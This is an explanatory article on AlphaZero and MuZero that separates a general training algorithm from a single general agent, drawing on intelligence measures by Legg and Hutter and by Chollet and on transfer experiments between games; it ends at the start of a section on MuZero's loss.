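# General algorithms and general agents: what AlphaZero and MuZero showed

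## Two meanings of "general" in AI

AlphaZero is a game-playing system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented in 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and beat a champion program in each. The same algorithm trained the networks for all three games, but the network that plays chess cannot play Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) briefly notes that DeepMind trained "a separate instance" for each game.

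The word "general" in that title describes the algorithm. In the phrase "general AI" it usually describes a single system that can do many kinds of task. The two meanings are easy to confuse because people are general in both senses. Someone who learns chess and then Go can play both games, but AlphaZero's algorithm produces a separate player for each game.

### How AlphaZero learns a game

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward for how well things went, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. AlphaZero receives a reward only at the end of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss.

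The part that changes is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, written θ. AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of how the game will end (v): (p, v) = f_θ(s). Before training, θ is random, so AlphaZero plays randomly.

The training games come from self-play, in which the current network guides the moves of both sides. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead along several hundred simulated lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly but also explores neglected ones, and it averages the estimates at the ends of the lines. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so training moves p towards the search's choice. Training also moves v towards the game's actual result. Hyperparameters are settings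 that people choose before this process starts, such as the number of simulated lines per move or the size of each change to θ.

The chess network cannot play Go because a Go position does not fit its input and none of its outputs represents placing a stone. It takes an 8×8 board and returns probabilities for 4,672 conceivable chess moves, whereas the Go network takes a 19×19 board and returns probabilities for 362 moves, one per point plus a pass. Even if both games used a common format, the chess network would still lack the parameters for good Go, because it was trained only on chess.

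### Two definitions and a scale

Let e stand for a task, such as one game, A for a training algorithm and h for its hyperparameters. One training run gives one set of parameters:

θ_e = A(e, h)

Let G be a set of tasks, each with a fixed score that counts as competent. The algorithm has **algorithmic generality** over G if, with h held constant, every θ_e is competent at its own task e. A trained system has **single-agent generality** over G if one θ is competent at every e in G. Neither phrase is DeepMind's. Algorithmic generality allows a training run to produce parameters for a task chosen in advance, while single-agent generality requires existing parameters to work for whichever task in G comes up.

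In practice h is only nearly constant. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games except for the random noise that keeps the search exploring, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also supplied the rules and a board format for each game. The notation above includes this human work in e without showing it separately.

Single-agent generality has a weaker form, in which the agent met every task in G during training, and a stronger one, in which the developers held some tasks back. Together with algorithmic generality this makes a scale of three steps:

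1. One algorithm produces a competent player for each of many tasks, in separate training runs.
2. One trained agent is competent at many tasks, all of which it met in training.
3. One trained agent is also competent at held-out tasks, which it did not meet in training.

The second step can be achieved trivially by putting the chess network and the Go network into one file and adding a line of code that chooses between them by board size. The combined parameters satisfy the definition. To assess any claim about the second step, we therefore also need to know whether the tasks share parameters and whether training on one helps or hurts the others.

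Combining networks cannot achieve the third step, because nobody has a network for the held-out task. This step requires that no one start a new training run for that task. The agent may learn as it goes, using its own built-in mechanisms, but if a developer applies A to the new game, the result again demonstrates a general algorithm rather than a general agent. Held-out tasks also vary in how much they differ from the training tasks. A new level of a familiar platform game and a wholly unfamiliar game may both be missing from the training data, but the unfamiliar game is a much harder test.

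### Can a training algorithm count as one agent?

A sceptic could argue that the difference between the first step and the other two is only a matter of labelling. Suppose one program contained the whole training procedure and, for each game it was given, started with an untrained network and trained it on the spot. From outside, it would look like one agent that masters many games. A well-known formal definition of machine intelligence supports this argument.

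Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gathered informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then put each part of that sentence into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and gives a probability for each possible next action.
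- **μ** is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. A game together with an opponent is an environment.
- **Σ_μ** adds up over every environment whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- **V_μ^π** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, counted from the very first step.
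- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much.
- **Υ(π)**, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

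The weights express Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They heavily penalize specialists such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and almost none elsewhere, so its Υ is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. A frozen AlphaZero chess network would also have a very low Υ, for the same reason.

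The sceptic's argument does hold up well against the paper when a program has its own training loop. Each V_μ^π starts from an empty history, so nothing an agent learns in one environment carries over to the next. Legg and Hutter note that a practical test which ran through environments in order would need to reset the agent's state each time, or the agent could learn the order. They also put no limits on what goes on inside π. They answer the complaint that a machine might do well by using a gigantic table of precomputed answers with "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer could run, and it has had no training. It starts with only the assumption that simpler environments are more likely and works out the rest from what it observes, so the best possible agent by this measure is itself a general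 learning procedure.

It is less clear how much reward such a program would earn, because V_μ^π counts reward from the first step and the total is capped. Rewards must therefore shrink over time. In one of the paper's example environments, the reward available at step k is 2^(−k), so more than 99 per cent of the total has passed by the eleventh step. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. A learner that had to play that many games inside the environment would become strong long after most of the reward had passed.

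It could avoid this loss by practising privately between its first observation and its first move, since Υ does not penalise computing time. But private practice requires the rules of the game, which AlphaZero gets from people. In Legg and Hutter's setting, the agent receives only observations and rewards. The 2017 system is therefore not yet the kind of agent the argument needs. It would have to recognise that it faces a new game, choose a format for the board, find out the rules and start the training run by itself. The sceptic is right about learning algorithms in principle, but Silver and colleagues did this work for the published AlphaZero.

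Υ is a definition rather than a test one can run, since no computer can calculate K exactly. Legg and Hutter also concede that the ranking of two agents may change with the choice of reference computer. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on turning the formula into a practical test, a task they described as "not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports considering performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them. The weights matter here because they determine how much a hard game like Go counts relative to many trivial puzzles.

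### What the skill cost

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) also allows an algorithm to be evaluated for intelligence. It separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. Chollet gives an example that closely fits AlphaZero, in which a training algorithm for games is the intelligent system and the finished network for one game is the skill program. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the process that produces it, and he compares a finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof, which are not themselves intelligent. For simplicity, he too lets the system start blank on each new task.

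People see strong chess play as a sign of general intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays well must have used general abilities to learn the game, and could have used them to learn much else. Chollet argues that this inference doesn't hold for machines, which can reach the same strength through knowledge built in by their developers or through unlimited practice. He imagines a simple look-up program that stores past situations and copies the action that suited the most similar one. Given endless data, it could "solve" any video game without learning anything that would help it play a different one.

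His measure of intelligence therefore divides skill by what went into it. Leaving out the weights for the value of each task and the chance of each course of training, it is the average over a set of tasks of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the share of the task's solution that the system holds before training begins, including anything its developers put there. *Experience* is the relevant new information it takes in during training. A slow learner that needs the same information several times accumulates more experience. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is not derivable from the system's starting state together with the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If the behaviour that worked in training also suffices in the test, the difficulty is zero. All these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest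 programs, as Legg and Hutter's K does, so nobody can compute this formula exactly either.

On this account, AlphaZero's three champions count for much less than their playing strength suggests, since people supplied the rules and the practice ran to tens of millions of games. Chollet's formula, taken literally, is even harsher, though he does not draw this conclusion himself. It measures information by program length, which ignores running time. Given only the rules of chess, a short program could in principle compute a strong player by brute force if it ran long enough. In this sense of information, a system that starts with the rules already holds nearly the whole solution. Its priors come out near 1 and its generalisation difficulty near 0, however many games it then plays. That seems too severe, because the result leaves out the enormous work of getting from the rules to good play, so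 Chollet's verbal argument about AlphaZero is more persuasive than his formula.

His evidence that practice can produce skill without breadth was OpenAI Five, a system built for the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

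Chollet's concern with built-in knowledge applies to the second and third steps of the scale. He argues that developers can prepare for each game in a benchmark of known games, and that adding more games does not turn a test of skill into a test of general ability. Any score on the second step is open to this objection because of how that step is defined. For the third step, he argues that tasks should be new to the developers as well as absent from the training data. He also discounts held-out levels of a known game, such as those in the CoinRun benchmark, because they are new samples of a familiar task.

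The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the benchmark published with the paper, follows these rules. Each task is a different puzzle with coloured grids and about three worked examples, and 200 of the 600 evaluation tasks are private. A typical person can solve most of the tasks without practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) extends the idea to interactive environments and counts how many actions an agent needs when it first encounters them.

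Accuracy and efficiency are separate quantities, so measuring costs adds information that a score alone doesn't give. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, finds systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differs by a factor of more than a thousand. Efficiency may not be the whole of intelligence, though. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's proposal, accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns of a practical risk that a benchmark made of one class of puzzle ends up measuring aptitude for that class.

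Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter mainly about built-in knowledge and scope. Neither main formula penalizes computing time, and both give slow learners lower scores. But Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, gives full credit for built-in knowledge, while Chollet's penalizes it. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment because they wanted a scale that did not depend on human beings. Chollet thinks no such scale makes sense. Physical fitness is a meaningful idea even though a very fit person, who can run, swim and climb, would not survive on the surface of Venus. Chollet considers intelligence likewise relative to a range of tasks, and for AI he thinks the sensible range is that of human tasks.

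### Two games, two rankings

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. It has two systems and two games of equal complexity, and each game has weight w in Legg and Hutter's sum.

The *trainer* is a learning program with no knowledge of either game. It trains a new network on each game by playing, so it ends up with two networks. It eventually plays perfectly, but it collects only 0.6 of the available reward because it loses a lot at first. The *joint network* is a single network trained on both games beforehand and then frozen, so it learns nothing more. It collects 0.9 of the reward in each game from the first move.

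For Chollet's ratio, suppose that both systems reach the required skill level, which has the value 1. Let the trainer, a slow learner, have priors of 0.1, experience of 1.9 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.4 in each game. Its ratio is 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.2. The joint network holds the full solution from the start, so it has priors of 1, experience of 0 and a generalisation difficulty of 0. Its ratio is 0 ÷ (1 + 0) = 0.

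| Measure | Trainer (two networks) | Joint network (one) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the finished play | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Υ, counting only the two games | 1.2w | 1.8w |
| Υ, with two unfamiliar games added | 2.4w | 1.8w |
| Chollet's ratio, the two games | 0.2 | 0 |
| Step on the scale | first | second |

On the two original games, the joint network scores higher on Υ, while the trainer scores higher on Chollet's ratio. Both results are correct because Υ measures what an agent can do from its first move, and the joint network can already do a great deal. Chollet's ratio measures learning, which the joint network does not do. Chollet would say that we should study the procedure that trained the network, and its score would depend on how much practice it had used.

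The third row reverses the order under Υ. It adds two unfamiliar games of the same weight, in which the trainer again gets 0.6 of the reward and the joint network gets none. The real Υ covers every computable environment, and nearly all of them are unfamiliar, so a frozen network would gain little from mastering even two hundred games. To catch up with the trainer, it would need some competence at unfamiliar games, which is the third step of the scale. Before giving credit for such a result, Chollet would also ask whether the network's builders had seen those games.

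## AlphaZero: one algorithm, three separately trained players

AlphaZero is a real counterpart to the trainer in that example, except that people supplied the rules of each game. DeepMind first described it in the preprint of December 2017. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full evaluation in *Science* as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Together, the details in the two papers show that AlphaZero used nearly the same method for every game but learned each one from scratch.

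### The training loop, step by step

Suppose that AlphaZero is in the middle of a training game. Before it moves, it runs 800 simulations from the position on the board. Each simulation walks down a tree of possible continuations. At every position s on the way, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gives the move. N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s,a) counts visits to the move, and C sets the amount of exploration. In *Exploring a Learning Architecture for General Game Playing*, Gunawan, Ruan and colleagues write the rule in this form for a program modelled on AlphaZero.

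The rule returns the search to rarely tried moves. Suppose, for example, that C is 1.25 and a position has two legal moves and 64 visits. The favourite has a probability of 0.9, 60 visits and an average evaluation of 0.10, which gives a total of about 0.25. The other move has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.08, which gives 0.28, so the next simulation tries it. If that move keeps turning out worse, its total falls as its visits accumulate, and the search returns to the favourite.

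When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the resulting v enters the averages of all the moves on the path. If the position ends the game, the game's result replaces v. After 800 simulations, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a list, π. Early in a training game, AlphaZero chooses its move at random in proportion to π, so that the games vary. Later in the game, it plays the most visited move.

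At the end of the game, every position in it becomes a training example with three parts: the position s, the search result π, and the final score z from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Training then changes the parameters θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the network's estimate. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal π. The third, scaled by a small constant c, penalises large parameters to reduce overfitting.

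For example, the search might give 70, 20 and 10 per cent of its visits to the three legal moves in a position. The network had given them probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent and estimated v = 0.3, and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The first term is 0.7² = 0.49. The second is about 0.99 and would fall to 0.80, its minimum for this π, if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares exactly. Training adjusts θ slightly to lower the total, averaged over a batch of 4,096 positions. The updated network then guides the search in new games, so the search starts from better guesses and produces better targets. A full run repeats this training step 700,000 times.

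Only a few parts of the loop depend on the particular game. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the board format, the scale of the exploration noise and the typical length of a game, which they used to decide when to cut a game off.

### What DeepMind removed from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero is a revision of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from earlier in 2017 that also learned only from self-play. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so each position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, and during search it evaluated randomly rotated or reflected positions so that errors would average out. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward and castling differs between kingside and queenside. DeepMind removed both techniques for all three games, including Go.

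AlphaZero also stopped selecting a best player. AlphaGo Zero used its best network so far to generate training games, and a new network replaced it only after beating it by a margin of 55 per cent. AlphaZero has a single network that is updated continually during training.

A third change was that DeepMind reused the same hyperparameters in every game without new tuning. It had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search by Bayesian optimisation, an automatic method of searching for good hyperparameters. Because AlphaZero's hyperparameters came from a Go program, chess and shogi are better tests than Go of whether they are general.

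DeepMind also changed the meaning of v. AlphaGo Zero used it to estimate the probability of winning, which is enough for Go, while AlphaZero used it to estimate the expected result, which allows for draws.

In Go, the first of these changes threw away useful information, yet AlphaZero still won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues take this as evidence that a general approach can match the performance of one that exploited symmetry. The comparison is limited because this version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for three days, and DeepMind eventually trained the program for 40.

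### What changed from game to game

The search, the loss and the main body of the network were the same for all three games. The *Science* paper names two exceptions to the fixed settings, the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves θ. In *Alphazero news*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a member of the AlphaZero team posted settings in which the learning rate starts at 0.2 for chess and shogi but at 0.02 for Go. The maximum length of a training game also differs, at 512 moves for chess and shogi and 722 for Go.

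These are small adjustments. The formats for positions and moves differ much more:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 8×8 | 9×9 | 19×19 |
| Input planes | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Numbers describing one position | 7,616 | 29,322 | 6,137 |
| Moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration-noise setting | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

A plane is a grid the size of the board with one number per square. In chess, six planes mark the squares of one player's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king, and six more mark the opponent's. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The input includes these 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, or 112 in all. Seven more planes give the player's colour, the number of moves so far, both sides' castling rights, and the number of moves without progress. The total is 119 planes, or 119 × 8 × 8 = 7,616 numbers.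 The input for Go has only 17 planes, with one for each player's stones in each of the last eight positions and one for colour.

The chess output describes a move as a starting square and one of 73 ways of moving from it. Of these, 56 are moves of one to seven squares in any of eight directions, eight are knight's moves, and nine are pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. With 64 starting squares, this gives 64 × 73 = 4,672 combinations. Shogi uses a similar system, with additional planes for returning captured pieces to the board.

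Suppose someone gives a Go position to the chess network. The network's first layer has parameters for 119 planes, but the Go position has 17. One could fill the missing planes with zeros and cut out an 8×8 corner of the board, but then parameters trained on pawns would be applied to stones, and the outputs would still describe chess moves.

Each run also began from random parameter values, so the three runs produced completely different parameters θ_e. In the notation of the previous section, A stayed the same and h stayed nearly the same.

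### How well the three networks played

DeepMind tested the networks against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and against AlphaGo Zero. The results of the two papers agree closely, although the conditions differed:

| | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
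| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won |
| Go, against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% of games won |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Training time for Go | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Training games for Go | 21 million | 140 million |

The *Science* paper gives the better evidence for chess. Its match was ten times as long, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the same number as in the championship it had won. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. All independent training runs reached a similar level, so AlphaZero's strength did not depend on one lucky start.

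The two papers describe rather different training runs for Go, so figures for how much training AlphaZero needed depend on which run is meant. Both runs had 700,000 steps, but the later paper's run generated more than six times as many games. Its network overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after 74,000 steps and 30 hours. The preprint's network took 165,000 steps but only 8 hours.

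### The cost of one more game

The training times allow a rough calculation of what each additional game costs. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, to generate the self-play games. In the *Science* version, the costs are:

- Chess: 5,000 TPUs × 9 hours = 45,000 TPU-hours, or about 5 years on one chip
- Shogi: 5,000 TPUs × 12 hours = 60,000 TPU-hours, or about 7 years on one chip
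- Go: 5,000 TPUs × 312 hours = 1,560,000 TPU-hours, or about 178 years on one chip

The 16 newer TPUs that updated the network's parameters add about 0.3% to the chip count. The preprint's shorter Go run would take 170,000 TPU-hours, roughly a ninth as much.

These figures are for full training runs. Training a champion-level player would take less compute. AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after 4 hours (20,000 TPU-hours) and Elmo after 2 hours (10,000 TPU-hours). It first outperformed AlphaGo Lee after 150,000 TPU-hours.

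A fourth game of similar difficulty would probably fall in this range. The chess run would not reduce the compute it needed, because the new network would again start from random parameters. Twenty new games would take 900,000 TPU-hours if each needed as much compute as chess, and people would have to design twenty formats. An agent on the third step of the scale would need no new training run.

### What DeepMind said it had achieved

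In the preprint, Silver and colleagues claimed that a general learning algorithm can start from a blank slate and reach "superhuman performance across many challenging domains". The claim is about an algorithm, and the results support it for three board games, which is fewer than "many" suggests.

The *Science* paper ends by saying that its results bring the field a step closer to "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game". A training procedure that needs a fresh run for each game could still fit this description, because it says only that the system "can learn to" master any game.

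*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the announcement on DeepMind's website, is less precise. It introduces AlphaZero as "a single system" that taught itself all three games, which a reader could easily take to mean one trained player. Further down, it explains that an untrained network learns each game, and it refers to the "fully trained systems" in the plural.

Two of DeepMind's leaders also connected the result to general AI that month, as VentureBeat (2018) reported from a press briefing at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. David Silver, the lead researcher, called AlphaZero the next step towards a "general-purpose learning system". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said it was "a stepping stone for us all the way to general AI". He reasoned that games are a convenient proving ground for algorithms that can later help with real problems. Results in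 three board games could not confirm or refute this prediction about where the algorithms will lead.

The announcement makes one claim that can be checked against the experiments. It says that AI systems can master a specific skill but often fail on "even slightly modified tasks", and that AlphaZero's ability to master three games, and potentially any game in which both players see everything, is "an important step towards overcoming this problem".

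### Are separate training runs evidence about modified tasks?

AlphaZero's results in chess, shogi and Go do not show whether a trained network can cope with modified tasks. DeepMind trained and tested the chess network under the same rules, so it could have achieved the same results against Stockfish whether it would adapt well to a rule change or play badly after the smallest one. Success in shogi and Go does not show that the chess network could adapt, because other networks played those games.

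DeepMind's claim is stronger if "system" means the whole program, including its training procedure and its developers' work. Stockfish depends on features and rules of thumb that experts chose for chess and refined over many years. If the rules changed, developers might have to redo much of that work by hand, while AlphaZero would need another training run. In this sense AlphaZero does reduce one kind of fragility. The announcement's next sentence supports this reading because it describes "a single algorithm" that learns to find new knowledge in different settings. Shogi and chess are also good tests because their rules suit the network less well than Go's do. The network detects similar local patterns all over the board, but a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's options depend on where it stands.

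*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), a later DeepMind study with former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, provided more evidence of this kind. It examined nine small changes to the rules of chess to learn how each variant would play before people had spent years trying it. One variant forbids castling, another counts stalemate as a win, and a third, Torpedo chess, lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board. When AlphaZero played itself at one minute per move, White scored 54.0 per cent in Torpedo chess and 50.8 per cent in ordinary chess.

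These are slightly modified tasks, and Tomašev and colleagues "trained AlphaZero from scratch" for each one. Every run used the same hyperparameters and lasted a million steps. The procedure evidently worked under nine changes of rules without new tuning. However, nobody could measure precisely how strong the resulting players were, because there were no established programs to compare them with. The group relied partly on Kramnik's judgement and considered it reasonable to assume similar strength.

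The study provides less evidence about the ordinary chess network. The board and pieces were unchanged, so that network could in principle have processed the new positions. Its search would also have used the new rules, and might have corrected some of the network's errors. Retraining made sense for researchers who wanted near-optimal play, so it does not prove that the old network would have failed. But because of the retraining, the nine additional successes are evidence only about the algorithm, and don't show what an already trained network can do under new rules.

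There is some evidence that AlphaZero was flexible within a single game. Silver and colleagues started chess matches from common human openings and from the positions of the 2016 championship, and AlphaZero won these matches too. However, it had played many of the human openings in its training games, and the rules were the same throughout.

### What happens when a network changes games

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran the missing transfer experiment on a smaller scale in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained networks with AlphaZero's method, then moved them to other games without further training (zero-shot transfer).

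Soemers and colleagues first had to deal with differences in format between games. Many game-playing networks end in layers of a fixed size, so they cannot be used on a different board. The researchers chose a design without such layers. They also used Ludii, a library of more than 500 games that describes positions and moves in a consistent way. When two games both had a plane for the first player's pieces, for instance, the new network could reuse the parameters attached to it. When types of piece had different names, a program compared their rules and matched the most similar ones.

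Each transferred network played 300 games against a network trained directly on the new game. Transfer between board sizes often worked well, and networks from small boards frequently won more than half their games on larger ones, in some cases all of them. Transfer to a different board shape or winning condition was much harder, and the transferred networks won appreciably more than 0 per cent of their games in only a few cases.

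Win rates were also close to 0 per cent for most transfers between distinct games. The largest exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a smaller form of shogi, which won 97 per cent of its games at full shogi. Networks trained on three shogi variants won between 20 and 50 per cent of their games at Hasami Shogi, a simpler related game.

A score near zero shows that the network lost to a specialist, but it might still have beaten a beginner. The specialists were also modest players, trained for 20 hours on a small set of machines. Training gets through fewer rounds in that time on a large board, so the shogi specialist was probably easier to beat. Even so, Soemers and colleagues provide more direct evidence about slightly modified tasks than any of DeepMind's matches do. A trained network could often handle a new board size, but it usually failed when the winning condition changed.

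They also trained the transferred networks for another 20 hours on the new game. This often helped, especially when both games involved completing a line of pieces. But networks that came from Diagonal Hex, where diagonal connections count towards a win, often did much worse at ordinary Hex than networks trained on ordinary Hex from the beginning. A general agent needs a way to keep what it learned in one game from hurting its play in another. AlphaZero never faced this problem because DeepMind trained a new network for each game.

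Plaat (2026) reaches a similar judgement in his textbook *Learning to Play*. He credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong, but also writes that "Strict transfer learning was not achieved" and lists the transfer of concepts between games among the open questions. The preface dates from April 2020, before the experiments with Ludii, so the list reflects the field at that time. The date does not affect his verdict on AlphaZero, which is if anything mild. He says that a shogi network cannot play Go *well*, but given the formats above, it cannot play Go at all.

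### Automating the work on each game

In general game playing, an older research field, programs must do more on their own. In its competitions, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, has about ten minutes to prepare, and then plays without human help. Its developers do not know which game is coming, so they cannot choose a board format or write advice for it.

Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, adapted AlphaZero to these conditions. They identified six assumptions in the original:

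1. One player's gain is the other's loss.
2. The game treats the players symmetrically.
3. There are two players.
4. They take turns.
5. The game has a board, and someone has designed a network for it.
6. The rules are known.

Their program, Generalised AlphaZero, dispenses with the first five.

The fifth is the most relevant here because it concerns the formats that DeepMind designed by hand. Generalised AlphaZero first translates the rules into a large network of true-or-false statements, such as whether a certain square is occupied or a certain move is legal. The test games needed between 1,000 and 5,000 of these. The program uses them all as input to a neural network, whose layers it also constructs automatically. Each layer is half the size of the one before until only about 50 units remain. A separate branch for each player then widens to cover that player's possible moves, and also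 predicts the player's reward. Because each player has a separate reward, the program can learn games in which players cooperate.

Goldwaser and Thielscher chose Generalised AlphaZero's hyperparameters on one version of Connect-4 and then tested it on four games against UCT, a standard form of tree search that evaluates positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. In Breakthrough, a race between two rows of pawn-like pieces, Generalised AlphaZero won 49 or 50 games out of 50 after 400 games of self-play, which took just over ten hours. It also did better than UCT in a three-player version of Pacman, mainly because it played the ghosts well. It never overtook UCT in Babel, in which three players build a tower together.

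Gunawan and colleagues built a similar program and found the same weakness in Babel. They also warned that easy comparisons can mislead, because in Breakthrough their trained program beat plain tree search when both could run only a few simulations per move, but lost its advantage when both could run more. Both groups tested against opponents far weaker than Stockfish, so their programs handled a wider range of games but played far below AlphaZero's level.

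Both programs still train a new network for every game, but they automate some of the steps between the rules and that network. The published AlphaZero was not yet the self-training agent that the sceptic in the previous section imagined, because people chose the formats, supplied the rules and started each run. Generalised AlphaZero comes much closer, because it chooses its own format and a competition program could start its own training.

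One remaining difficulty is that full training runs took about 30 hours for most of the games on a single graphics card, while the competition allows ten minutes. Goldwaser and Thielscher think faster hardware and better code could close part of the gap. They also argue that the time limit should not define the field, since a system that improves when it has longer to learn a new game is still valuable. The other difficulty is that they kept the sixth assumption, so their program still needs a complete and exact statement of the rules. MuZero was DeepMind's attempt to do without such a statement.

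## MuZero: a wider range of games, still one network per game

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of a game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a neural network's predictions for all three instead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested it on AlphaZero's three board games and on 57 video games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The Atari games also required MuZero to handle a single player and points scored during play.

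### Three learned functions

MuZero's network has three parts, which share one set of parameters θ and train together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a grid of numbers called the hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
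- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

The superscript k is the number of imagined steps into the future. The function f does the same job as AlphaZero's whole network, and g replaces the rules. To look three moves ahead, the program applies h once and then g three times, without using the real game.

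The hidden state only has to lead to good predictions of reward, value and action probabilities, so it need not look like a board or a screen. David Silver told Kahn (2020), in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I*, that the system can make up an "internal fiction about how the world works" as long as its results match reality.

### One move, from screen to action

Suppose that MuZero is playing Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts.

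1. The program collects the last 32 frames, shrinks each to 96×96 pixels, and splits it into red, green and blue planes. It adds one plane for each of the last 32 actions, because an Atari action may have no visible effect. The input therefore has 128 planes, or about 1.2 million numbers.
2. The function h compresses this input into a hidden state of 256 planes, each a 6×6 grid, or 9,216 numbers.
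3. The function f gives a first estimate of the best action and of the points to come.
4. The program runs 50 simulations, choosing actions at each step by nearly the same rule as AlphaZero. When a simulation tries something new, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and f evaluates that state.
5. Each simulation updates the average value of every action on its path.
6. The program picks an action according to the number of visits each one received, and repeats it for four frames. Then the process starts again.

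The fifth step differs from AlphaZero's because a player can score points before the game ends. Suppose a simulation has three actions, with predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and f estimates a value of 50 for the last state in the simulation. MuZero multiplies rewards by a discount γ = 0.997 for each step of delay, so the path is worth 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0 + 0.997³ × 50, or about 59.5.

The exploration term in the search rule is scaled for values between 0 and 1, so a value of 59.5 would far outweigh it. MuZero therefore rescales each average using the lowest and highest values in the search tree so far. If these are 40 and 65, an average of 59.5 becomes (59.5 − 40) ÷ (65 − 40) = 0.78. Schrittwieser and colleagues rejected the alternative of supplying each game's maximum score because it would have added knowledge about particular games.

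In training games, the sixth step includes some randomness, which decreases over the run. If three actions received 30, 15 and 5 visits, MuZero at first chooses them with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. In the last quarter of training, it raises the visit counts to the fourth power before converting them to probabilities, which gives the most-visited action a 94 per cent chance.

### The loss

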